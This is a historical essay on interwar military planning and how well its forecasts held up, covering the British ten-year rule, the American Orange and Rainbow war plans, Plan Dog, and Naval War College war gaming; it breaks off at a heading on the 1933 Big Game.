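# Interwar Military Planning for Future Wars and How Its Foresight Fared

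## What planners faced after 1918 and how to judge their foresight

Interwar military planning was the effort by the major powers' armed forces, between 1919 and 1939, to foresee and prepare for the next great war. Officers in Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States wrote campaign plans, played war games on charts and floors, ran exercises with real fleets and divisions, estimated how many people bombs would kill, and counted the factories that could make shells. The Second World War then tested nearly all of this work within a few years, so historians can compare many official forecasts with what happened. People preparing for rapid progress in artificial intelligence now ask what they can learn from this record.

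### What the First World War left unsettled

The officers who began planning in 1919 had just seen their profession's forecasts fail. Before 1914, most soldiers knew how deadly modern firepower had become but thought attacks could still succeed, and most naval officers expected a decisive battle between lines of battleships. Instead, the Western Front was deadlocked for years, and the one large fleet action, at Jutland in 1916, was indecisive. Nikolas Gardner argues in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online that the war's military lessons were never obvious, and the last year of fighting on land supports this view.

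In March 1918 the German army opened an offensive with a short, intense bombardment of explosive, shrapnel and gas. Small units of elite infantry then went around the strongpoints and broke the British line, but the gains shrank as the best-trained men became casualties. At Amiens on 8 August, British and Commonwealth infantry with tanks and aircraft advanced up to eight miles in a day, but so many tanks broke down or fell to anti-tank weapons that the Allies could not repeat the feat before the armistice. Most of the final victory came by a slower method. Infantry took a limited objective behind a very heavy barrage, waited for the guns to move up, and then attacked again. An observer could reasonably conclude that the tank had ended trench warfare, or that artillery had. The evidence was also becoming outdated while people debated it, since by 1923 the British Vickers medium tank could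 reach twenty miles an hour.

German submarines sank nearly 12 million tons of shipping, and in early 1917 British leaders feared that hunger would force Britain out of the war. Convoys (merchant ships sailing together under escort) and rationing reduced the danger. The threat from submarines in a future war depended partly on ASDIC, a new British underwater detection device that no navy had yet used in a war. The Royal Navy's air service had grown during the war from about 100 aircraft to nearly 3,000. Its officers were still planning a torpedo attack on the German fleet in harbor when the fighting stopped, so the attack was never tested.

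German airships bombed Britain from 1915 and German airplanes from 1917, and the British bombed Germany in return. The raids hurt morale in both countries but had a negligible effect on the war's outcome, so anyone who thought a bigger bomber force could break a nation had little evidence for it. The war had also drawn whole economies into the fighting. *Between the Wars*, a chapter of the British official history of the war economy, describes how British officials came to see the armed forces as merely "the cutting edge" of a mechanism that included every department of state.

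The military historian Williamson Murray thinks interwar planners were lucky in one respect. In *Two Lectures* (2002), he points out that almost every major change of the Second World War had appeared in early form by November 1918, including combined arms (tanks, infantry, artillery, engineers and aircraft fighting as one force), submarine warfare, strategic bombing and the aircraft carrier. Planners could see the directions of change, but not how far each would go or which would matter most against which enemy.

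### Small budgets, tired publics and rival services

Planners had little money and shrinking forces. The US Army fell from 846,498 people in June 1919 to 131,959 four years later. Congress authorized 280,000 enlisted men in 1920 but funded fewer than half of them from 1922 to 1935. Mark Watson's *Prewar Sentiment and Its Effect on the Army*, part of the US Army's official history, quotes George Marshall, later the Army's chief of staff, as saying that a battalion he commanded in those years could muster barely 200 men, when most armies put 800 to 1,000 in a battalion. As late as the 1939 budget, research and development got $5 million out of $454 million in military spending. Britain's Royal Air Force had more than 250,000 men at the armistice, according to a minister's statement in Hansard's *Royal Air Force*. The Spectator (1919) reported a government plan to cut it to 35,000 by the following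 March.

Few voters objected to small military budgets. Gibbs, in *Grand Strategy*, the British official history of rearmament, writes that the British could justify the bloodshed of 1914–18 only as a war to end war, which left them unwilling to think through how another might start. Watson writes that American newspapers of the period contain hardly any protest against small military budgets, but that a pollster later maintained that by 1935 the public wanted to spend more than Congress did. Congress was slow to act. In early 1940, with Europe already at war, it cut an urgent Army request from 166 airplanes to 57 and allowed no four-engined bombers, which one opponent called "aggressive" weapons.

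The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 long-service volunteers, including 4,000 officers, and banned it from having tanks, aircraft and heavy artillery. Hans von Seeckt, who commanded that army from 1920 to 1926, set up fifty-seven committees to study the First World War. He asked them what situations nobody had foreseen, how useful prewar views had been in dealing with them, and which problems were still unsolved. Murray knows of no other major effort to examine the war's lessons, apart from some work at the American headquarters in France. He thinks the saying that armies prepare for the last war is mostly wrong, because most armies never studied that war.

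Within each country the services competed for the same money. Britain had no ministry of defence. RUSI's *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities* describes how the ministers for the navy, army and air force each negotiated the best deal they could with the Treasury every year. The Royal Air Force dated only from 1918, and both older services saw little need for it, so its leaders had a strong interest in believing that bombers could win a war on their own. In the United States the growing air arm took its men from the infantry, artillery and engineers. Forecasts about air power were therefore also bids for money that would otherwise go to the other services. That is a reason to read them warily, but not to assume they were false.

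### The ten-year rule

British planners had a further handicap. On 15 August 1919 the War Cabinet told the service departments to prepare their spending estimates on the assumption that the empire "will not be engaged in any great war during the next ten years". According to Peden (2009), in *Retrenchment and rearmament, 1919–1939*, the purpose was to help the chancellor of the exchequer, the finance minister, make the cuts needed to balance the budget. The ten-year rule was therefore a budget instruction worded as a forecast. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then chancellor, persuaded the government to keep restarting the ten years until the Cabinet decided otherwise. The Cabinet cancelled the rule in 1932.

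As a forecast, the rule did better than its reputation. The 1919 version was right, because Britain fought no great war before August 1929. The 1928 decision was also right, by about a year. Every renewal after September 1929 was wrong, because Britain declared war on Germany in September 1939. The problem was the rolling form, which put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to end the assumption. Churchill went further than the rule in the 1920s, when he saw not the "slightest chance" of war with Japan in his lifetime (International Churchill Society, 2012), but Japan attacked in 1941, while he was prime minister.

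It is less clear how much the rule damaged the forces themselves. Jonathan Fennell's *Interwar*, a chapter of his history of the British and Commonwealth armies, disputes the popular story that Britain disarmed. Total defence spending was £114.7 million in 1924/25 and still £113 million in 1929/30, and as a share of national output it was not much lower in the mid-1920s than in the years before 1914. *The Triumph of Treasury Control and the Ten-Year Rule, 1925–26* (Ferris 1989) dates the Treasury's victory over the services to 1925–26, well after the rule began. Spending was lowest in 1932/33, at £103 million, during the Depression, which would have squeezed the services under any rule.

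The harm to planning is easier to show. The Chiefs of Staff could not tell anyone what war to prepare for, because officially there was none. In 1928 the committee responsible for military supplies asked whether the next war would take place in mountains or on level ground, in a hot climate or a cold one, and with or without railways, but it got no answer. The planners had only a distinction between little wars and "great" ones. Someone once proposed defining a great war as one with more than three-quarters of a million men under arms, but the definition that lasted was a war engaging the whole resources of the nation. With so little to go on, officials could write sensible essays about rationing or inflation, but they could not work out how much steel or shipping the country would need, or by when. According to *Between the Wars*, British planning did not come to mean decisions with numbers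 in them until around 1935.

### Who planned, and what they wrote

Most of the planners belonged to general staffs, bodies of trained officers who plan for a whole army or navy instead of commanding part of it. The Allies abolished the German general staff at Versailles, and Seeckt moved its members into his new officer corps. In Britain, planning went through the Committee of Imperial Defence, an advisory body of ministers and experts under the prime minister. From 1923 it included a sub-committee of the three service chiefs, and by 1938 nearly 900 people took part in the Committee's sub-committees.

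The United States had the Joint Board, which the secretaries of the Army and Navy had created in 1903 with four officers from each service. The board could only advise, and its recommendations needed the approval of both secretaries and sometimes the president. War colleges, where experienced officers went back to study, did much of the thinking that staffs had no time for. Murray gives the most credit to the Naval War College at Newport, Rhode Island, which trained almost every notable American admiral of the Second World War.

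Interwar planners produced three sorts of document, and a country could be good at one and poor at another. A war plan is a written scheme for fighting a named enemy or coalition, with objectives, phases and forces. The best-known examples are the American color plans, which gave each country a code color, such as Orange for Japan and Red for Britain. The Joint Board approved a joint plan, the Army and Navy each based their own plan on it, and field and fleet commanders wrote plans to carry those out. Louis Morton, in *The Beginnings of Pacific Strategy*, also from the US Army's official history, calls some of the early color plans little more than abstract exercises. The first Orange plans were statements of principle that officers hoped to follow if war came.

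Doctrine is the agreed and taught way a force expects to fight, whoever the enemy is. The British Army set out its doctrine in the *Field Service Regulations*, issuing four editions between the wars. French doctrine centered on the "methodical battle", a tightly controlled advance at the pace of the artillery.

A mobilization plan lays out how to turn a peacetime army and economy over to war, specifying how many men are needed, in what units, with which weapons, and by what date. The American plan of 1937 started from 280,000 regulars and 450,000 part-time soldiers of the National Guard and added 270,000 recruits to make a million. But the regular army had about 165,000 enlisted men at the time.

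### Four questions about foresight

The planners' foresight can be judged in several ways, which often give different answers. The simplest is to ask whether their forecasts were accurate. Gibbs finds that British prewar plans described the first months of war in northwestern Europe and some later operations in North Africa fairly well. They described neither the German conquest of western Europe nor the Japanese advance across Southeast Asia, which together determined what sort of war Britain had to fight.

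One test of planning is whether the preparation helped even where the forecast was wrong. Seeckt's officers took up mobile warfare because they had to imagine defending Germany with 100,000 men against much larger French and eastern European armies. That war never came, but the methods they worked out for it served a mass conscript army very well when it attacked France in 1940. Training and habits of analysis can carry over to a war that nobody predicted, which a fortress or a timetable usually cannot.

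An unready army is weak evidence that its planners failed to see what was coming, because others may have ignored their warnings. American generals warned Congress year after year, though the law forbade them to argue for more money than the president's budget contained. In December 1923 General John Hines told a House committee that the Army needed 150,000 men and that this figure was in the official reports. A committee member admitted that he had not seen any of those reports. In 1939 General Malin Craig, the retiring chief of staff, wrote that money voted that year would take two years to turn fully into military power, but newspapers gave his warning little coverage.

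Whether acting on a forecast changed the outcome is the hardest question to answer, because it requires guessing what would have happened otherwise. Britain and France rearmed, and in the first half of 1940 they built 1,412 tanks to Germany's 558. Fennell reports a consensus among historians that the two allies had enough equipment to avoid defeat, but France still fell in June.

Poison gas shows why a forecast that prevents its own fulfilment is hard to tell from a false alarm. By 1918 every army on the Western Front used gas, and military planners between the wars widely agreed that it was effective. In 1944 the American and British chiefs of staff had a plan to drench German cities with phosgene and mustard gas. Yet no army used gas in military operations in Europe between 1939 and 1945. Anyone who had predicted gas warfare there was wrong, but the prediction may well be why it didn't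 happen. Each side expected the other to retaliate with gas, prepared to do the same, and held back. The cases where armies did use gas fit this explanation. Spain in Morocco, Italy in Ethiopia and Japan in China all faced opponents with little means of retaliating, and Japan never used gas on American or European troops. The evidence is still circumstantial, and Gardner says only that fear of retaliation "seems" to have restrained the leaders.

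### Traps in judging

Hindsight distorts the record most, so the fair test of planners' foresight is what they could have known at the time. Murray warns that historians who work backward from the German breakthrough of May 1940 or the Battle of Midway easily find the decisions that led there and leave out the arguments and accidents. A French manual of 1920 told officers to use tanks on the offensive and "in mass", while most German officers of the 1930s expected a long war of national mobilization and improvised when Hitler started a war too early. This evidence contradicts the familiar story of 1940, in which the Germans learned from the last war and the French refused to. Peden adds a similar caution about judging the 1920s, when Britain faced no pressing danger and had real economic troubles.

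Successes are also better known than failures. Singer, in *Lessons on Defense Strategy from the Interwar Years*, urges present-day officers to imitate the people who worked out carrier tactics, amphibious landings and tank warfare before they had proper equipment, some of them using cars with "tank" painted on the side. The advice may be good, but successes alone cannot show that war games and experiments caused them, since forces that failed may have used them too. Singer does include some failures, such as the British Air Ministry's purchase of more than 700 Gladiator biplanes as faster monoplanes were making them obsolete.

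Finally, a victor's wealth can hide poor foresight, because rich countries can survive bad forecasts. In 1939 the combined output of the British and French empires exceeded that of Germany and Italy by 60 percent, and the United States was richer still and had an ocean on either side. Watson worried that the triumphs of 1944–45 would make people forget the dismal beginning of the American war and the consequences of having prepared so late. Murray proposes a better standard than final victory. Since all planners get part of the future wrong, he judges them by whether they got it less wrong than their opponents and then adapted faster. But adapting faster also depended partly on having time. Some American soldiers first saw the bazooka, which let a single infantryman threaten a tank, aboard the ships taking them to the war.

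## Written war plans: Orange and Rainbow compared with the war that came

American officers began studying a war with Japan in 1906 and kept revising their plan for it, War Plan Orange, until 1938. The war came three years later, so Orange allows an unusually full comparison between a written plan and real events.

The problem was mostly distance. The United States had taken the Philippines and Guam from Spain in 1898, and Manila is more than 5,000 miles west of Hawaii but close to Japan. By 1911, when Rear Admiral Raymond Rodgers wrote an influential version of the plan, the outline of the war was familiar. Japan would seize the American islands, the American fleet would fight its way across the Pacific and beat the Japanese fleet, and a blockade would then force Japan to make peace. The First World War made the crossing harder, because Japan took the Marshall, Caroline and Mariana islands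 (except Guam) from Germany, and these lie across the direct route from Hawaii to Manila. In 1922 the United States also agreed by treaty not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam. The Joint Board's planning committee called that treaty "a broken reed upon which to lean for protection".

### The through ticket to Manila

The Joint Board approved its first postwar Orange plan in 1924. It relied on the "through ticket," sending the fleet straight across the Pacific to Manila. The planners reasoned that only a superior fleet in the western Pacific could cut Japan's sea trade. Such a fleet needed a large harbor for fuel and repairs, and Manila Bay was the only one the United States held west of Hawaii. The Army garrison therefore had to hold the bay for about six months, until help arrived.

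*Scylla and Charybdis* (Cannon, 2012) examines what this required of the Army under Orange. The Army was to have 50,000 soldiers in Hawaii ten days after war began, ready to sail four days later. Another 15,000 would follow within the month to recapture Guam and relieve marines holding islands in the Marshalls and Carolines. But the Army had only about 119,000 enlisted men in 1924. About 63,000 of them were in the continental United States, and 46,000 of those were occupied with training part-time soldiers and preparing for mobilization. The Army had recently had trouble assembling 9,000 men in a test of Plan Tan, the plan for intervening in Cuba.

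Officers at the time noticed the problem. In 1923 students at the Army War College wrote that an expeditionary force of 50,000 was "easier to create in a G1 Appendix" (the personnel annex of a plan) "than in fact". Three student committees drafted their own versions that year, and all three began by capturing islands and put off going to the Philippines by up to six months. General Hugh Drum, who ran operations and training on the General Staff, told the planners to revise their plans to fit the Army that existed.

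The 50,000 stayed in the plan, partly for political reasons. When Leonard Wood, the governor-general of the Philippines, learned that some planners thought the islands indefensible, he protested to the secretary of war that American honor was at stake, and the secretary agreed. The planners then made the figure feasible on paper by assuming at least thirty days of mobilization before the fighting started, without specifying what warning would lead a president to order it.

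The 1928 plan was more careful. It allowed for war without notice and cut the force due in Hawaii to 16,000 after thirty days and 55,000 after sixty. The planners openly weighed attacking within three months against waiting two years for full mobilization, and preferred the earlier attack because Japan would use the delay to fortify what it had taken. They rejected a northern route through the Aleutians and leaned toward sailing directly to the Philippines, but left the fleet commander free to take islands along the way. The garrison's main task became holding the entrance to Manila Bay rather than defending the city and the whole bay, after a 1927 finding that it could do no more.

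### Giving up on an early relief

In 1933 General Stanley Embick, who commanded the harbor defenses at Manila, wrote that carrying out the Orange plan with the forces available would be "an act of madness". He proposed either a massive buildup in the Philippines or a withdrawal to a defensive line from Alaska through Hawaii to Panama. The Navy was also losing confidence in the through ticket, partly because the relief fleet lost a 1933 game at the Naval War College. A 1935 revision made capturing bases in the Marshalls and Carolines the first stage of the campaign. Seizing and building up island bases in turn was safer for the fleet but slower, so Manila would probably fall before help arrived.

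Embick later became the Army's deputy chief of staff. Colonel Walter Krueger, who had written most of the Army's part of the 1924 plan, had come to hold similar views and now headed the War Plans Division, the Army's planning office. In November 1937 the Joint Board called the existing Orange plan "unsound in general" and asked for a new one. The Army's planners wanted to defend the line from Alaska to Panama and commit to nothing further, while the Navy's planners insisted on a plan to defeat Japan. The two sides deadlocked twice before two senior officers worked out a compromise in February 1938.

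Historians read the compromise differently. Cannon thinks the 1938 plan proposed no action beyond holding the defensive line. Morton, in *Germany First*, describes a second stage in which the Navy, if no threat appeared in the Atlantic, would attack the Japanese-held islands and work its way west. The plan's text supports Morton's reading, since it refers to further strategic plans from which the president would choose. The 1938 plan resembles what the Navy did in the war only on that reading.

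The garrison in the Philippines was to delay the Japanese, withdraw to the Bataan peninsula and defend the mouth of Manila Bay. The planners did not promise relief or give a date for it. They accepted that the islands would be lost, though no government had announced this. Civilian leaders had never given them a clear decision on whether to defend the islands properly or leave them. Adolphson (1990), in *The Fulcrum of Necessity*, finds this lack of national policy guidance throughout interwar planning.

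### Orange and the Pacific war

| Matter | Orange plans | The war of 1941–45 |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese opening moves | Japan attacks American islands, possibly without warning, and leaves other countries' territory alone | Japan attacked without warning and took Guam, Wake and the Philippines, but also Malaya, Hong Kong and the Dutch East Indies |
| Pearl Harbor | Local defense plans cover a surprise air raid, but the campaign begins with an intact fleet | Japanese carrier aircraft sank or damaged all eight battleships in the harbor |
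| Loss of the Philippines | The garrison holds the mouth of Manila Bay for six months; the 1938 plan contains no promise of relief | The last major stronghold in the bay surrendered after five months; American forces returned in October 1944 |
| Island advance | From 1935, through the Marshalls and Carolines | Through the Gilberts, Marshalls and Marianas, bypassing Truk, the main Japanese base in the Carolines |
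| Bases | First Manila Bay, later captured island anchorages | Captured lagoons such as Majuro and Ulithi, with floating docks and supply ships |
| Blockade | Ships and aircraft cut Japan's sea trade | Submarines did most of the work and began within weeks |
| Decisive battle | The two battle fleets meet in the western Pacific | Aircraft carriers dominated a series of battles from 1942 to 1944 |
| Duration | A long war, which an early offensive might shorten | Three years and nine months |
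| South Pacific campaign | None | Guadalcanal, the Solomons and New Guinea, 1942–44 |
| How the war ends | Economic pressure, with "further action" if that fails; no plan to invade Japan | Blockade, the bombing of cities, two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack; Japan surrendered before a planned invasion |

The Orange planners did best on geography. Between November 1943 and August 1944, American forces under Admiral Chester Nimitz advanced almost 2,000 nautical miles, from the Gilberts to within bombing range of Japan. *Early Plans for a War with Japan*, a chapter of the Marine Corps' official history, notes that planners had studied this westward line of attack for decades. They did worst on technology and politics. Orange has no South Pacific campaign because the planners imagined a war between two countries, with no Australian ally whose supply line needed protection. They also treated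 surprise air attack mainly as a problem for Hawaii's defenders and did not build a campaign around the possibility that one would succeed, although the Navy had practiced such raids in its own exercises.

Edward Miller, whose *War Plan Orange* (1991) is the leading history of the subject, judges the plan a success. He writes that most unexpected developments fitted easily within the plan's framework and that "only a few surprises compelled wartime leaders to depart from it", a passage Murray (2014) quotes at the head of his chapter, *US naval strategy and Japan*. Murray writes that he once admired the German army's interwar innovations most, but nearly thirty years later American innovation impresses him far more.

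Two things weaken this verdict somewhat. The first is that a broad plan is easy to reconcile with events, and Train (1993), in *War Plan Orange*, a review of Miller's book, quotes Miller's remark that the Navy painted its plans "on canvases of heroic size". The second is that there were few ways to cross the Pacific, as the 1928 planners found when they compared the routes. Morgan, in *Planning the Defeat of Japan*, an Army study of Pacific strategy, observes that strategists in wartime have far fewer real options than one might imagine. If so, geography explains part of the match between plan and war, and officers who had never seen Orange might have chosen much the same route in 1943.

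But early planning was still useful, because a navy has to order its ships before a war starts. Orange involved such long distances that the Navy asked for fast, heavily armed submarines that could cross the Pacific. The Navy meant them to work with the battle fleet, but they proved valuable for sinking Japan's merchant ships instead.

Cannon makes the more serious charge that the 1924 and 1928 plans "would have led to an early defeat". He argues that losing the Philippines would have made the war longer and bloodier, but that losing most of the fleet and the Regular Army on the way there would have been catastrophic. His evidence is better for the 1924 plan than for the 1928 plan, which he elsewhere in the study calls feasible, provided the garrison could hold out for six months. He compares the plans only with what the American Army could do, not with Japanese strength, so he cannot show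 who would have won.

The danger still looks real in light of Japan's plans. The Japanese navy intended to let the American fleet come west, wear it down with submarines and aircraft, and then fight it near Japan. An American commander following the "through ticket" plan would have sailed into the battle Japan was preparing for, with no repair yard for his largest ships closer than Hawaii.

Miller and Cannon can both be right, because they are mostly judging different plans. The broad campaign that Miller praises became usable only in the mid-1930s. If war had broken out in 1925, the fleet commander would have had a plan that required 50,000 soldiers the United States did not have. The planners had time to correct this because Japan did not attack until 1941.

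They may also have gained from the planning itself. Cannon thinks Orange was most valuable because the Army and Navy learned to plan together, and Adolphson thinks the strategists trained in the process mattered more than the plans they wrote. This is plausible but hard to measure. Krueger is the clearest example, since in 1945 he commanded the army that retook Luzon, the island he had once planned to relieve.

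### What the other color plans were worth

Most of the color plans concerned unlikely wars or small interventions. Besides Tan for Cuba, they included Green for Mexico, Purple for a South American republic and Brown for an uprising in the Philippines. Red, the plan for war with the British Empire, seems the strangest today. Morton explains that Britain was the only European power with enough battleships and bases in the Western Hemisphere to threaten the United States. The planners imagined a war growing out of commercial rivalry. They would have sent most of the fleet to the Atlantic and used large ground forces to capture British bases in the region, which in practice meant invading Canada. Red was useless as a forecast, though the planners themselves thought the war very unlikely.

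Red-Orange, the plan for a war against both Britain and Japan, was no more realistic. A 1923 Army draft began by stating that such a coalition was unlikely, and the Joint Board never adopted a joint plan. But the planners had to decide what to do if they could not attack in both oceans at once. They chose to seek a decisive victory in the Atlantic, where they would face the stronger enemy and where an attack could reach the industrial northeast, while holding on in the Pacific with minimum forces. They expected humiliating defeats in the Pacific at first, but hoped Japan might prefer to negotiate once Britain was beaten.

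With Germany in Britain's place, this is close to the strategy the United States followed after 1941. Morton thinks the exercise proved "immensely useful", and he notes that the planners of 1939 argued in much the same way. His evidence is the similarity of the arguments and the continuity of the planning staff. Officers without that earlier work might have reached the same answer, since attacking the stronger enemy first is an old idea. But in preparing Red-Orange, the planners had worked through the consequences of that choice, including the loss of the Philippines, before any crisis forced them to.

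Testing the Tan plan gave the Army a small but real measurement of how fast it could gather troops. The result contradicted the assumptions in Orange, but the planners kept those assumptions.

### From one enemy to several

Orange was a reasonable plan while Japan was isolated and the most likely enemy. By late 1937 Japan had joined Germany and Italy in the Anti-Comintern Pact, an agreement directed against international communism, and had invaded China. Sending the fleet across the Pacific might now leave the Atlantic open to Germany. The assumption that the United States would fight without allies also looked doubtful. That December the Navy sent its chief planner, Captain Royal Ingersoll, to London for informal talks about working with the British against Japan.

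After the Munich crisis of September 1938, the Joint Board asked its planners what the United States should do if Germany, Italy and Japan all threatened it. They reported in April 1939 that in a two-ocean war the country should defend itself in the Pacific and put the security of the Western Hemisphere first. They could not tell who America's allies would be, so they proposed a separate plan for each of several situations. The Joint Board approved the proposal, and in June it defined five Rainbow plans.

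| Plan | Major allies | Main effort | In the Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow 1 | None | Defend the Western Hemisphere as far south as the bulge of Brazil | Stay on the defensive until the Atlantic is safe |
| Rainbow 2 | Britain and France | Defeat Japan while the allies handle most of the Atlantic war | Attack at once |
| Rainbow 3 | None | Secure the hemisphere, then fight Japan much as in Orange | Attack early |
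| Rainbow 4 | None | Defend the whole hemisphere, including southern South America | Stay on the defensive until the Atlantic is safe |
| Rainbow 5 | Britain and France | Send forces to Africa or Europe to defeat Germany and Italy | Stay on the defensive until Germany and Italy are beaten |

The planners were poor at guessing which Rainbow they would need. They finished Rainbow 1 first, because all the others depended on it. When war began in Europe, they thought Rainbow 2 fitted best, and the Army wrote four drafts of it over the winter. In April 1940 they gave Rainbow 4 the lowest priority. Germany attacked France on 10 May, and by the end of the month the planners had dropped their other work and completed Rainbow 4, because they now feared that the United States would face Germany alone. They also began Rainbow 5 in May, but France's surrender in June made the draft obsolete.

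Having several plans made it easier for the planners to change course, though it did not make them better forecasters. They had already defined each situation, so they could turn to a neglected plan when circumstances changed. With Orange, when the world situation changed, planners had argued for months over whether the one main plan still applied.

In June 1940 the planners expected Britain to be defeated. General George Strong, head of the Army's War Plans Division, recommended sending the Allies no material aid beyond what the United States had already promised. He thought American supplies could not affect the outcome and that the United States was probably next on the Axis list. President Franklin Roosevelt correctly thought Britain would still be fighting six months later, and he wanted to keep helping it. Strong may not have been foolish to plan for a British defeat, given how much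 it would have harmed the United States, but his prediction was wrong, and acting on it would have made that defeat more likely.

### Plan Dog and Rainbow 5

By the autumn of 1940 Britain had survived the German air attacks, and Japan had signed an alliance with Germany and Italy. In November Admiral Harold Stark, the Navy's professional head, wrote a memorandum setting out four courses of action, lettered A to D:

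- A: concentrate on defending the Western Hemisphere, with security in both oceans.
- B: prepare a full offensive against Japan, with British and Dutch help, and stay on the defensive in the Atlantic.
- C: give as much military help as possible in two theaters at once, to Britain in Europe and to British, Dutch and Chinese forces in Asia.
- D: prepare for a strong offensive in the Atlantic as Britain's ally, and stay on the defensive in the Pacific.

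Stark chose D, which was "Dog" in the military spelling alphabet of the time, so the paper became known as Plan Dog. He argued that American security depended on Britain's survival. If Britain won decisively, the United States could win everywhere, but if Britain lost, "we might, possibly, not win anywhere". He did not think Britain could defeat Germany alone, or that blockade and bombing would be enough. Victory would require beating the German army on land, with large American forces in Europe or Africa. A war with Japan would draw those forces away, and even a limited one might be hard to contain. He recommended course A for as long as the United States stayed out of the war, along with secret staff talks with the British.

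The Navy had spent decades preparing to fight Japan, so it was conceding a lot by admitting that Japan would have a freer hand in Asia. The Army agreed readily because its chief of staff, George Marshall, had suggested a defensive Pacific strategy in June. Roosevelt avoided committing himself. In January 1941 he put the chance of a simultaneous German and Japanese attack at one in five, and by December the United States was at war with both.

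American and British officers held fourteen meetings in Washington between 29 January and 29 March 1941. Their report, ABC-1, made the early defeat of Germany the first aim and called for an air offensive, the early elimination of Italy and the capture of bases for a final attack on Germany. The allies would stay on the defensive in the Far East. The British wanted the American fleet to help protect Singapore, but the American delegates thought this would be "a strategic error of incalculable magnitude" and refused.

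The Joint Board's planners then revived Rainbow 5 and based it on ABC-1, finishing on 30 April. Roosevelt read both papers but approved neither, and asked to see them again if war came. Marshall reasoned that the president had not disapproved them either, and the services went ahead with detailed planning. Rainbow 5 implied that the Philippines, Guam and Wake would be lost.

Rainbow 5, the plan in force when Japan attacked, correctly predicted a coalition war, American landings across the Atlantic and early defeats in the Pacific. Roosevelt and Churchill confirmed its Germany-first strategy within weeks of Pearl Harbor, and Morton writes that nobody successfully challenged it afterward. But the Pacific soon stopped being a defensive theater. American forces attacked at Guadalcanal in August 1942, and at the end of 1943 the United States still had slightly more men deployed against Japan than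 against Germany.

The planners' largest omission was the Soviet Union, whose army went on to do most of the fighting against Germany. Their list of allies left it out but included Greece and Yugoslavia, although Germany had overrun Yugoslavia and mainland Greece by the day they submitted the plan. Hitler invaded the Soviet Union seven weeks later.

### Coalition war in the classroom

Fighting alongside allies was a less new idea to the Army in 1939 than its official plans suggest. In *The Road to Rainbow* (2003), Henry Gole found that Army War College students had been studying coalition war since the mid-1930s. Cannon, drawing on Gole, dates a course called "Participation With Allies" to 1932. In its exercises, students fought Japan, Germany and other enemies, and they added more countries to the existing war plans over the years.

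How much this influenced the official planners is less certain. Carter (2019), in *Chasing Emergence*, a study of interwar Army planning, quotes Gole's view that the difference between War College plans and official ones is "a distinction without a difference". There is a good argument for this, since the college did studies for the General Staff every year and its graduates moved into planning jobs. But the Joint Board approved the 50,000-man relief force a year after the 1923 students had shown it was a fiction. Students could explore a problem years before their superiors faced it and still be unable to change the plan. Their coalition studies probably had more influence because the officers who had worked on them were in senior staff posts when events made the subject urgent.

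### The return to the Philippines in 1941

Nearly three months after the planners finished Rainbow 5, the War Department began to reverse the plan's assumption that the Philippines would not be reinforced. In July 1941 Japan moved into southern Indochina, and Roosevelt froze Japanese assets and recalled Douglas MacArthur, a former Army chief of staff, to command American and Filipino forces in the islands. The Army now had the B-17, a four-engined bomber that could reach the Philippines by way of Pacific islands and, its supporters hoped, sink an invasion fleet at sea. Nine arrived in September, and by December there were 35. The War Department intended to have well over a hundred there by the spring.

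The B-17 seemed to offer a solution to a problem that Orange planners had failed to solve for two decades. The Army could not get 50,000 men to Manila in time, but perhaps a few hundred airmen could make Japan hesitate. However, the American Army had never used the B-17 in combat, and the airfields had few anti-aircraft guns and little radar. If Japanese leaders learned of the buildup, they would also have a reason to strike early, since the force would be a threat before it could defend itself.

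MacArthur wanted to defend all of the islands and meet the enemy on the beaches instead of withdrawing to Bataan. Marshall approved the change that autumn. MacArthur's staff then placed supplies near the beaches and on the central plain of Luzon, as the new plan required.

Japanese aircraft attacked Clark Field, the main bomber base, about nine hours after news of Pearl Harbor reached Manila. They caught the bombers on the ground and destroyed about half of the B-17s in the Philippines. The main Japanese force landed on Luzon on 22 December, and MacArthur's half-trained Filipino divisions could not hold the beaches. The next day he returned to the old Orange plan and ordered a retreat to Bataan. His troops withdrew skillfully but had to leave much of the food behind, and in early January the men on Bataan went on half rations.

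A well-fed garrison might have held out longer, and its men would have been in better condition when captured, but it would not have saved the Philippines because no relief was coming. The bombers also failed to deter Japan, although nobody can know whether the full force would have done better in the spring of 1942. More than 70,000 American and Filipino soldiers surrendered on Bataan on 9 April. Corregidor, the fortified island at the mouth of Manila Bay, held until 6 May, a month short of the six months the Orange planners had counted on.

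## War games at the Naval War College

The 1933 game that helped end the through ticket was one of hundreds that officers played at the Naval War College in Newport between the wars. In *The Blue Sword*, a study of the college's outlook, Vlahos (1980) counted 318 surviving game records. Japan was the enemy in 127 of the 136 strategic games among them. By his count, the class of 1932 spent 304 of its 326 course days on games.

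### How a game worked

The students formed two teams. One usually commanded the American fleet, called Blue, and the other commanded either the Japanese fleet, called Orange, or the British fleet, called Red, as in the war plans. Over the year, each student played on both sides.

Each game began with a paper describing the situation. Every student used it to write an "estimate of the situation", the college's standard method of reaching a decision. He worked out his mission, compared the two forces, listed what the enemy could do and what he could do himself, then chose a course of action and wrote his orders. The staff criticized the estimates and gave each team an agreed version to play from.

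Strategic games took place on charts. Each team plotted its movements on tracing paper without seeing the other team's, and umpires combined the tracks on a master plot. The umpires told a team about enemy ships only when its own ships or aircraft would have met them. If the main fleets met, play moved to a large floor marked in squares, where eight inches stood for 2,000 yards and a lead model of a battleship was less than an inch long. Screens hid the fleets from each other until they would have come into sight. Players sent written messages, and the rules added delays for coding, transmitting and decoding them.

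Each move on the floor covered three minutes of battle. Damage was measured in penetrating hits from a 14-inch gun. A battleship could take 15 to 20 hits before sinking, a cruiser three to five and a destroyer about one. To score a ship's gunfire, players looked up the damage its guns would normally do to that target at that range. They multiplied this figure by fractions for damage already suffered, enemy fire, a recent turn, smoke or bad light, and subtracted the result from the target's remaining life. The full procedure had 45 steps. Jon Scott Logel, a professor at the college, says in the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a recorded discussion, that scoring three minutes of fire could take 57 minutes.

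The rule book eventually reached 160 pages, and the staff revised it every year, partly using results from exercises at sea. Rules for aircraft filled a quarter of the book, almost three times the space given to gunfire, so even officers who had never flown spent much of the year working out what aircraft could do.

A critique followed each game. In the early 1930s Captain Wilbur Van Auken ran a research department that compared results across classes and kept files of lessons. The course also included a month-long Big Game, which usually simulated all or part of the current plan for war with Japan. In 1927 the college's president told students that what they were about to act out would shape the rest of their careers, as the naval historian Norman Friedman recounts in a 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution.

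### The 1933 Big Game

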